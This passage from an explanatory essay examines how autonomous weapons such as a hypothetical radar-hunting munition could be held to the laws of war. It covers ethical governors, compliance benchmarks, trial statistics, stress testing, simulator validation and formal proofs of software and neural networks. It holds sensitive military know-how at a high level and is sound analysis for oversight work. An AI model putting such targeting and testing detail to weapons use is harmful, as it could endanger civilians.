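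Adding up the error rates gives an upper limit on how often this happens. Suppose that, among flights that end in a dive, the position entry is wrong in 0.1%, the radar entry in 5%, the protected-object entry in 2% and the stop-order entry in 1%, and that the clocks are never wrong. Then at most 8.1% of dives break the rule in the real world, even though the software kept it every time. This limit holds whether or not the errors occur together. Testers have to measure the rates among dives, not among all the vehicles the munition detects, because a false match can cause a dive.

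Rewriting the formula cannot lower the 8.1% much unless the new version requires better evidence, such as data from a second sensor that fails for different reasons. The commander can also lower it by choosing a square with fewer things that could be mistaken for a radar.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, who argued that machines could behave better than soldiers, also designed a component to hold a weapon to written rules. The "ethical governor", which Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated in simulation in 2009, takes its name from the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It works as follows:

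1. The weapon's controller proposes an attack, and the governor intercepts the command before it reaches the hardware.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "target within kill zone". A target counts as identified only if the sensors' certainty passes a threshold that planners chose for the mission.
3. It retrieves the constraints that apply. Those from the laws of war sit in a long-term store that nobody can alter without a special two-key permission, and those from the rules of engagement sit in a short-term store for the mission.
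4. It tests the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one.
5. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
6. It searches through weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target without hitting anything prohibited. It estimates the harm and looks up in a table whether a target of that military importance justifies it. If no combination passes, it blocks the attack.

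In one demonstration, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and proposed to attack them. The governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor permitted the strike after finding a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

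The design's strengths are that a lawyer can read each constraint and that the weapon can fire only when there is a positive reason to and no prohibition applies. But Arkin's group assumed that the weapon could identify targets accurately, and it made up the weapon statistics and the table of acceptable harm. Few people doubted that software could apply such rules to correct information, and the demonstrations showed only that it can.

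It is unclear whether any military took up the idea. Arkin told the writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get little or no feedback from the US Department of Defense. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers later described a related, hypothetical system in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023). Its legal tests follow the targeting cycle, the series of assessments that commanders make before they assign force.

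### The Glass Box

Arkin's governor has to be built into the weapon's control system, but *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for people who cannot see or alter the software. The method turns a value into norms, which require or forbid conduct, and then turns the norms into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. Statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C" link the upper levels.

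For the munition, the value might be protecting the sick. In a war with a static front and good maps, staying at least 300 metres from every listed clinic might count as respecting that value. The observable requirement is then that no dive ends within 300 metres of a point on the list. Anyone who disagrees can point to the step they reject. For example, a doctor might object that field hospitals move and the list is a week old.

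Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapted the method to military drones and extended the norms to their operators. The worked example is a surveillance drone, unarmed because some of the researchers were uncomfortable with an armed one. It must stay in its area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone and avoid an area of electronic warfare. Before the flight, staff check that they know these boundaries, plan a route and get approval. Afterwards, they compare the route with the boundaries and list any violation in the debrief. Verdiesen modelled both procedures as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from stage to stage as the staff complete each check.

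Nobody checks the drone during the flight, because Verdiesen assumed it might be out of contact. If a surveillance drone strays, its operators can correct the problem after it returns. A munition that strays may already have killed someone, and it will have destroyed any records it did not transmit.

Schipper compared the method with the Dutch interviewees' experience and concluded that it suits some norms much better than others. An outside observer can tell whether a weapon fired beyond a boundary or failed to abort when its confidence dropped. For distinction and proportionality, the observer sees only that the weapon reported a high score and fired. To judge whether that score was trustworthy, someone has to open the black box and examine the training data and earlier testing.

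### Orders that come with code

A more recent proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), keeps the legal text and the machine rule side by side. A planner would write a mission order in the usual format and attach pieces of code to its paragraphs. Each piece would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice that someone must receive. The paragraph would keep its ordinary legal meaning, so the code would only have to cover the conduct that the machine must carry out or avoid, not everything a lawyer would read into the order.

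A separate component, the "legal interlock", compares each proposed act with the code. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to another control system. A machine-learning component can add a denial but cannot overturn one. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone loses contact in the mountains. An onboard chip keeps applying the rules, and the drone's authority to act expires at limits set beforehand in the order.

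Escalating does little when a munition has lost its link, so its specification would have to treat "escalate" as "deny". Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions.

### What ASIMOV has produced

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American military, is trying to measure compliance on a scale. Its *ASIMOV* programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme builds no weapons. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

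ASIMOV's most concrete public result appears to be a test framework that Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe in *REBAR*. They credit DARPA's funding without naming the programme, but several of them work for Kitware, one of its seven contractors, and others work for Duality, whose simulator they used. Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was working on ASIMOV with Kitware.

Diller and colleagues began with five principles for military AI, such as "reliable" and "governable", and broke them down step by step into 135 observables that a computer can score. One observable is whether a drone recognises a vehicle. In an illustrative version, the drone passes if its detector reports the vehicle with a confidence above 0.35 in at least half of the images showing it. Each test also has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on factors such as rain, fog and altitude.

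They then had a simulated drone search for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 variations of a scenario. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often broke the rule against marking targets close to civilian bystanders, even in tests with a low difficulty rating. A test of target recognition alone would not have revealed this failure. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the drone where bystanders are likely.

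However, a drone can score higher by failing a test. The score for a group of observables is the difficulty of the easiest one the drone passed. In the paper's example, a drone that passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest test, its score rises to 50, and only a separate confidence figure, which drops from 100% to 66%, shows the failure. A buyer who compared the scores alone would prefer the worse performance. The difficulty ratings also need care because each test takes the rating of its easiest factor, so a flight in thick fog but no rain counts as easy.

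### Rules that are easy and hard to write down

Area and time limits are the easiest rules to formalise because metres and minutes have agreed definitions, and testers can check the munition's position and clock readings against more accurate instruments. False navigation signals can still make the recorded position wrong, but a dive 300 metres outside the permitted square clearly breaks the rule.

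Protective symbols are harder to write rules for. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal have standard shapes, so a designer can write "do not dive if the detector finds an emblem" and measure how often the detector misses one. But a thermal camera may not show a painted emblem, and emblems can be small or dirty. The emblem rule also covers only part of the law on medical vehicles, which are protected even when nobody can see their emblems and can lose that protection if soldiers use them to attack.

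Surrender depends on what a person intends. A designer could measure whether someone's hands are above their shoulders, but soldiers also raise their hands to climb a wall or carry a stretcher, and a wounded soldier may be unable to raise them. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, which is even harder to recognise. Under guidance the Red Cross published in 2009, direct participation depends on whether an act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it would cause the harm directly, and whether its objective purpose is to support one side against the other, whatever the person's state of mind. A camera may show a man carrying a metal tube towards a road without showing whether he is going to fire a rocket or repair a drain. A score for "hostile act" would hide the fact that the designers had to guess.

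### Proportionality and limits fixed in advance

Proportionality is the hardest rule to formalise. Written as a formula, it requires expected civilian harm to stay within a limit that rises with the military advantage. Most people would accept that the limit should rise, but neither the law nor the data determines how fast, because there is no common unit for a disabled radar and a dead child. Reasonable commanders would set different limits for the same advantage. The advantage also depends on the rest of the battle, so the same radar may be vital before an air raid and unimportant afterwards.

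Dividing the problem into parts helps only a little. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that one could split harm to non-combatants into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm. Somebody would still have to estimate all five and decide how much each one counts. Where a principle has no satisfactory measure, the proposal leaves it to the commander to assess before choosing a course of action.

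One reply is that the machine does not have to weigh anything. Commanders could send it only to places without civilians, judge particular strikes themselves beforehand, or attach a "price tag" to each type of military equipment, such as one expected civilian death for a radar and none for a lorry. With price tags, the machine would estimate the harm and compare it with the set number. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, similarly distinguishes a fixed rule, in which the input "radar station" leads to the output "fire", from a system that uses its own discretion and so takes on a commander's role. The table in Arkin's governor counts as a fixed rule because people decide what goes into it.

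This reply answers the objection about a common scale, at least as an objection to machines, because human commanders have no such scale either and still make these judgements. But a limit fixed in advance can go out of date. Suppose a commander accepts a risk to one civilian because aircraft will cross the square at 12:30, and headquarters cancels the raid at 12:10. The munition will still apply the limit that made sense at noon. To be safe, the commander would have to set the limit for the moment in the hour when the target is least valuable, which for many targets means allowing no expected civilian deaths.

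A limit of zero is simple to write: do not dive if there is anybody other than the radar's crew within 150 metres. But the software then has to detect people, and a camera in the air cannot see a family asleep in a farmhouse. The commander could have the software treat every building as occupied. That might work for a radar in open country, but in a square full of villages the munition would rarely be allowed to attack anything.

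## Testing by field trial and simulation

To stay within the commander's limit on wrong matches, the munition's network may mistake at most about one in 6,300 other vehicles for a radar. Testers have to check whether the network meets that rate and whether the rest of the munition obeys the five conditions on a dive. They start with cheap, crude tests that cover many situations and finish with a few expensive, realistic ones.

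### From recorded pictures to live flights

Testers begin with single components and recorded data. To test the camera network, they run it on labelled pictures of radar vehicles, lorries, buses and cranes and count its mistakes. They can get through 50,000 pictures in an afternoon and learn which vehicles the network confuses, at what distance and in what light. But the pictures are fixed in advance, so if the real munition would turn for a second look at a doubtful vehicle, this test cannot show what it would see.

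The developers must not have the test pictures, because they could tune the network to them, even unintentionally. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the US Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data. Testers withhold this set from the developers, and it must include unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs.

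It isn't always obvious what to test as one component. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, point out that the same recognition algorithm might help steer a tank or choose targets, and its output may feed several other algorithms. A good result in one role may mean little in another. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

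In a simulation, the network's output steers a virtual munition, and each turn changes the next picture the network receives. Testers can so find faults in behaviour, such as a munition that circles a crane until its allotted hour runs out. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) envisages simulations that run through trillions of scenarios faster than real time. However, some control software runs properly only at normal speed, and speeding it up can make the results less realistic.

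In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers put the munition's actual computer on a bench and feed it simulated pictures and signals. This can reveal timing faults. For example, if the network needs 0.15 seconds to process each picture on the flight computer, but the software runs a cycle every 0.1 seconds, the munition may decide to dive based on an old picture. Testers also deliberately cause failures by cutting the navigation signal, filling the memory or restarting a clock, and check that the munition aborts safely.

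Live trials start on a closed range, where testers control what the munition meets. They can mix real and simulated elements, for example by flying a real munition while feeding its receiver signals from a simulated radar. In the final, operational tests, ordinary crews use the weapon in a realistic exercise. Testers may discover that crews misread a status light, or that a stop order takes four minutes to get through headquarters.

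Field trials can expose weaknesses quickly. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, tested small long-range attack drones in Alaska. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* explains that the drones had to navigate and hit targets while testers tried to jam their signals. According to Air Force Times, neither participating company did as well as the unit expected, and in one scenario a drone made by AV repeatedly failed to find its target.

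The guidebook advises testers to move back and forth between the stages. They run large batches of cheap tests to find the conditions in which the result is uncertain, then conduct live flights in those conditions, since a flight that is sure to succeed or fail teaches them little. If a live result contradicts the simulation, they look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and repeat the earlier runs.

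### What a classifier's score means in the field

Suppose the network detects 95% of radar vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of other vehicles (these numbers are also invented). On a test set of 1,000 pictures of radar vehicles and 1,000 of other vehicles, it nominates 950 radar vehicles and 10 others as targets, so about 99% of its nominations are correct.

In the square, the other vehicles again far outnumber the radars. A full search yields on average 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 correct nominations and 0.01 × 995 = 9.95 wrong ones, so about two thirds are wrong. In general, if a share r of the vehicles are radars, the network detects a share d of them, and it raises a false alarm on a share f of the rest, then the proportion of correct nominations is:

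dr / ( dr + f(1 − r) )

Testers can measure d and f, but r depends on where the crew launches the munition. A test report should therefore state the detection and false-alarm rates separately, not just a single figure such as "99% correct", so that the commander can combine them with an estimate of the traffic in the square.

Improving the detection rate would barely help, because a network that found all five radars would still make almost ten wrong nominations if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

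A second sensor helps more. Suppose the receiver confirms a signal for 80% of the radars that the camera nominates, but for only 5% of the wrongly nominated vehicles. The averages then fall to 3.8 correct nominations and about 0.5 wrong ones. This calculation holds only if a vehicle that fools the camera is no more likely than others to fool the receiver. A crane parked beside a transmitting radar may fool both, so testers need to fly both sensors together over such scenes as well as test each on a bench.

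### How many trials are enough

Suppose the munition completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, and the trials were independent, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. Testers usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce a clean record no more than 5% of the time. Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate. The 95% confidence means that a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass this test at most one time in 20. One failure makes the requirement considerably harder to meet:

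| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Testers should decide before they start how many failures they will allow. If they plan 2,995 trials and see one failure, they can rule out only failure rates above about 1.6 in 1,000. If they then add 1,747 trials and claim the original result when there are no more failures, the munition has two chances to pass. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

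Engineers will want to fix whatever caused the failure, but the repaired munition is a different weapon from the one that passed the earlier trials. Most of those trials probably still count if the fault was a loose connector. But if the engineers retrained the network, its behaviour may have changed in any situation, and the safest course is to restart the count of trials from zero.

Trials are also seldom independent. Suppose the munition makes 3,000 passes over 30 vehicles, 100 over each, and never fails. If its mistakes depended only on which vehicle it was looking at, the last 99 passes over each would add nothing, and the testers would have only 30 independent trials, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1 between passes over the same vehicle, the 3,000 passes would count as roughly 275 independent ones and would rule out only rates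 above about 1.1%. Testers would usually learn more from adding 30 vehicles than from making another 3,000 passes over the first 30. Results can also be correlated when trials share a pilot, a production batch or a week of good weather.

No army will fire 2,995 munitions at targets to test one requirement. An army can fly most trials with the dive disabled and count a wrong decision to dive as a failure, but it will still need simulation. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence such as simulated flights. This can make many live flights unnecessary, but if the earlier evidence is bad, the testers will become confident too early.

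### Looking for rare failures

Random trials are a slow way to find a failure that happens once in 100,000 flights. Testers have several ways of searching more deliberately.

In a designed experiment, testers choose combinations of conditions to learn as much as possible from each flight. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as fog or clear air and netting or no netting, produce 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen flights can cover every combination of settings for any two conditions. But six flights cannot cover all eight combinations for any three conditions, so they may miss a failure that occurs only with fog, netting and a low sun together. They may also miss an intermittent failure. If the munition fails in one out of five foggy flights, testers need 14 foggy flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Real weapons face many more than ten conditions, and the guidebook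 puts the number of possible combinations in the billions or trillions.

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure happens. Testers simulate dangerous conditions much more often than they occur, then correct for the difference. For example, suppose one flight in 1,000 meets dense fog over a camouflaged crane, and the munition fails in 20% of those flights and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is 2 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulated flights would produce about two failures, too few for a good estimate. If testers put the fog and crane in half the flights, they get about 1,000 failures. Because this makes the condition 500 times too common, they count each failure as 1/500 of a failure, which gives about two in 10,000 flights. Both methods give the correct rate on average, but importance sampling gives a much more precise estimate from the same number of flights.

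Ding Zhao and colleagues used this method for self-driving cars in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2017). They built a statistical model of how human drivers cut in front of other cars, based on recordings of ordinary traffic in Michigan. They then skewed the model towards dangerous manoeuvres, using a computer search to find the most efficient amount of skew, and tested a simulated automated car against it. The method was 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary simulation, so 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of normal driving. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles that had learned from traffic data when to make a dangerous move.

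These results would be harder to apply to weapons. Both groups knew from recordings how often drivers do dangerous things. Armies have much poorer records of what a weapon will meet, and an enemy can change its behaviour. If the munition's testers guess that one flight in 1,000 meets fog and a camouflaged crane, but the true figure is one in 100, their estimate of the failure rate will be ten times too low.

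Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. A search program controls everything in the simulation that is normally left to chance, such as gusts, glare and sensor noise, and picks a disturbance at each moment. It earns a large reward if the run ends in a failure and loses points for every unlikely disturbance it used. Since the probabilities of independent events multiply, the program adds up their logarithms, and the failure with the highest total is the most probable one. The program also earns points for near misses, such as a crane that scores 0.96, just below the threshold for a dive, and these points guide the search toward a failure.

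For the munition, the program might find a sequence in which a gust tilts the camera (a 1 in 20 chance), glare hides part of a crane's boom (1 in 50) and the receiver picks up a stray pulse (1 in 10). If these events are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in 10,000. This sequence is more worrying than a burst of sensor noise that looks exactly like a radar but would occur only once in the life of the universe.

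Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, when they stress-tested a prototype system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Their program needed no access to the system's internal state. It found more near-collisions than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more probable, both in encounters with one other aircraft and in encounters with several. Engineers can examine each path to failure and fix the cause. But the probability of one path is not the system's failure rate, because there may be thousands of other paths, and a search that finds no failures may have missed them.

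### Checking the simulator

All this depends on the simulator behaving like the real world in the respects that matter. To check, testers fly live trials, recreate each one in the simulator with the same vehicles, weather and flight path, and compare the results. They should write down the simulator's predictions before the flights, so that nobody can adjust the simulator to fit the results. The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. If simulated munitions land within 3 metres of the aim point and real ones scatter over 10 metres, the simulator will underestimate the danger to bystanders even if both groups are centred on the same spot.

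Comparing simulated and real failure rates directly is rarely practical. To confirm a predicted rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need the thousands of live flights the simulator was meant to replace. They would do better to compare something every flight produces in quantity, such as the network's scores. With its dive disabled, the munition could score 20,000 views of vehicles in 20 flights over the square. If real cranes score consistently higher than simulated ones, the simulator probably underestimates false alarms, and testers can see this before any crane has crossed the threshold.

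More simulated flights cannot correct an error in the simulator. Suppose it draws every crane clean and with its boom fully folded, and the network mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a radar. Real cranes are dirty, with ropes hanging from them and booms half folded, and the network mistakes one in 500. A million simulated cranes would give a precise estimate of the error rate that was 20 times too low. The searches for rare failures would be affected by the same error. They might also produce failures that depend on a quirk of the simulator and could never happen outdoors, so testers should try to reproduce the important ones with real equipment.

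The error is even harder to notice if the developers trained the network on pictures from the same simulator. The network may have learned to recognize radar vehicles by unusually sharp shadows that appear only in the simulator. It would then do well in simulated tests but badly in the field. The Pentagon's manual allows synthetic data in the independent test set, so testers need to check that this data did not come from the software that produced the training pictures.

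A simulator that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. A close match with live flights on clear days gives little reason to trust its simulation of fog. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of major weapons. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) argues that testers must validate simulations rigorously and continuously because live tests cannot cover every combat scenario. This is difficult even for well-funded programmes. DOT&E still lists the lack of an adequate set of accredited simulations, with well-understood limits, among the top five challenges for the American missile defence system.

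### A radar-hunting missile on the test range

A major weapon may get very few live trials, as one recent American test shows. The missile tested, the Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile – Extended Range (AARGM-ER), does a job similar to the invented munition's. It is launched from an aircraft and follows a radar's emissions, then switches on its own small radar so that it can still find the target if the enemy stops transmitting. Its testers describe it as an air-to-ground missile and do not mention autonomy or AI.

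According to DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, the Navy attempted three firings in the 2025 fiscal year against a realistic air-defence target at China Lake in California. One succeeded. The missile showed problems in the other two, and range safety staff ended one of those flights after release. The Navy then stopped firing until it had dealt with the faults.

If the three firings were independent, one success would be compatible with any true success rate from about 1% to 91%. DOT&E reasonably concluded that the data did not support even a preliminary judgement of the missile's effectiveness. Engineers still learned from the failures what to repair, which is often the main value of an early trial.

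The Navy had also made only limited progress in collecting data to validate its simulation, partly because some of the failed tests produced little or no data. DOT&E recommended more captive-carry flights, in which an aircraft carries the missile without releasing it. Like flights of the munition with its dive disabled, these can produce a lot of sensor data without using up a missile. They cannot test the rocket motor, the separation from the aircraft or the warhead, so the Navy still needs firings. The missile can fly farther than most test sites allow, so for some shots the Navy and the Air Force had to fire from one test range at targets in another.

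The Navy planned to declare the AARGM-ER missile ready for initial use before formal operational testing began. TWZ's *Navy Still Pushing To Field New AARGM-ER Radar-Busting Missile This Year* (2026) reports that the Navy was aiming to do so in September 2026 but would buy none for its own use in the 2027 fiscal year. American purchases would resume after the missile had completed its tests and software updates. There was already a backlog of more than 150 missiles to build.

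### The guidance and the doubts

In March 2023 Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs told a House of Lords inquiry that it was unclear whether any "proven effective methods" existed for testing non-deterministic systems, by which Ovink meant less predictable and more adaptable ones. The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records three reasons: the same test may give different results when repeated, the place of use may differ from the place of testing, and the data or the algorithms may change after deployment.

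These difficulties are not equally serious. Testers can deal with varying results by repeating each test and estimating how often the system fails, as they would for artillery shells, which also vary in where they land. Differences between the test range and the battlefield are worse, because repeating tests on the range will not reveal them. An army can avoid changes after deployment by freezing the software, as the munition's designers did, and testing every new version before release.

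In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued general rules in Joint Service Publication 936, a directive on dependable AI under which verification and validation continue throughout a system's life. American guidance is more detailed about methods. Besides the manual and the guidebook on autonomous systems, it includes the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which calls for testing how people and machines work together and checking for behaviour that emerges only when components interact.

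The American manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as the munition's network did. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The Department of Defense guidebook is advisory and does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success. Methods for testing a weapon with a frozen, supervised network are now fairly well developed, but Ovink's doubt still stands for weapons that go on learning. Proving even the established methods would require comparing what the tests predicted with what the weapons then did in combat, and armed forces publish very little evidence of that kind.

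*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Officials acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The testing rules may soon change, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policy, guidance and manuals as part of a drive to field weapons faster.

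## Mathematical proof of software and neural networks

Testers who see 2,995 flights without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the next flight may still fail. A mathematical proof can cover every case in a stated set, including cases nobody thought to test. The proof requires a model of the system, a precisely written property and a list of assumptions. If the model is accurate and the assumptions hold, the system always has the property.

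For example, suppose the munition must never start a dive after a stop order arrives. Its software has a variable, *stopped*, that is false at launch. Engineers would show that the software sets *stopped* to true whenever an order arrives, that no line of the program sets it back to false, and that the munition can start a dive only while it is false. Together these facts show that the rule holds on every possible flight, whereas a tester could send stop orders at only a sample of the 36,000 cycles in an hour.

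### Ordinary software

The argument about *stopped* fails if another program on the same computer can overwrite that part of the memory. DARPA dealt with this kind of problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The programme's engineers used a microkernel called seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls which memory each program may use and which programs may send each other messages. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that seL4's designers had proved that its code does what its specification says. The proof rules out many common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

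The engineers worked first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. According to DARPA (2025), a team of friendly hackers could take over the vehicles remotely when the project started. The engineers then wrote down which components were allowed to communicate and had the microkernel enforce those rules. During a later flight, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

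The flight was only a test, and the proofs covered selected parts of the software. A similar design would stop a hacked camera program in the munition from changing *stopped* or starting a dive by itself. But the camera program must be able to send scores, so it could still report a score of 0.99 for a bus.

Proofs like these used to take an enormous amount of labor. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) estimates that seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or roughly half a working day per line of code.

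Formal verification now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash, and in the process found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

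The proofs total about 180 million lines. Writing them at the seL4 team's pace would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because machine-written proofs may be wordier and "does not crash" is a much weaker property than "does what the specification says". For example, a library could decompress every picture into a grey square without ever crashing. However, Claude also proved the stronger property that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows its published standard.

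Nobody has to read 180 million lines of proof to check them. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI makes things up along the way. People still have to trust the checker, the specification and the model of the computer. For Claude's proofs, that model consists of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

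Faults can also lie in the software that a proven program runs on. The blog kirancodes.me describes a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. Fuzzing this version found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

Proving properties of the final machine code reduces what people have to trust, because a faulty compiler cannot add errors afterwards. Claude's proofs do this for RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an entire Linux program on x86, a more complicated and much more widely used type of processor. Engineers would want a proof about the exact file they load onto the munition before launch, using a model of its flight computer.

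In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the example of the munition supports their argument. An AI could probably prove with fairly little effort that the software obeys the five conditions on a dive, but it could not settle whether the munition should carry on for two minutes after losing contact with its crew.

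### Decision logic

Software that never crashes can still make decisions that break the rules. Model checking is an automatic way to look for such decisions. A program called a model checker works out every state the decision software can reach and every step from one state to the next, and checks the rules at each step.

The temporal-logic rule for starting a dive is small enough to check exhaustively. While the munition searches, its software has to store whether each of the first four conditions held in the previous cycle and whether a stop order has ever arrived. These five yes-or-no entries give 32 possible states. In each cycle the software receives new values for the same five items, which gives another 32 combinations. The checker therefore has to examine at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 steps to cover every possible search, however long it lasts.

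If the rule can fail, the checker produces a sequence of events that breaks it. Suppose a dip in power causes a restart that resets *stopped* to false. If the engineers included restarts in their model, the checker would find the sequence in which a stop order arrives, the power dips, and the munition confirms a radar and dives. If they left restarts out, the checker would report that the rule always holds.

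The number of states grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Storing the munition's position to the nearest metre in a square of 10 km by 10 km would multiply that number by 100 million. Engineers therefore keep a single yes-or-no entry, *inside*, in the model and check the position calculation separately.

The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have developed model checking for agents, their term for programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Their checker runs the agent's actual code, rather than a simplified diagram of it, against every combination of sensor reports that the engineers allow. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues studied an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft and may have to choose between bad options in an emergency. An ethical policy ranks the agent's plans by the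 kinds of harm they risk. The researchers proved that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues applied the approach to convoys of automated road vehicles in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (2017). They proved, among other things, that a vehicle never starts to join a convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. They checked the timing in a separate model, which assumed limits on how long messages and manoeuvres take.

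In both cases the proof takes the agent's beliefs as given. It still holds if the aircraft believes a field is empty when there are people in it. The proof also assumes that the policy ranks the harms correctly and that the controls carry out the chosen plan. Fisher and Dennis have argued that proof can establish what an autonomous system will try to do, but can't guarantee what it will bring about in the real world.

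That is still useful for a weapon. If engineers have proved that the munition never decides to dive without a confirmed radar, and it then hits a crane, investigators can concentrate on why the software recorded the crane as a radar. The method also suits designs such as Arkin's ethical governor, whose constraints people wrote one by one, but not the munition's camera network, which contains no such constraints.

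### Bounds on a neural network

Even without readable rules, a frozen neural network is a fixed calculation, and engineers can prove things about its results. The simple function between layers is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and an engineer wants to prove that the output, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is never negative. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The method then bounds the output between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

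These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second, and interval arithmetic does not account for both terms using the same x.

The engineer can fix this by splitting the range at x = 1, where the second ReLU starts to produce positive numbers:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
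| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

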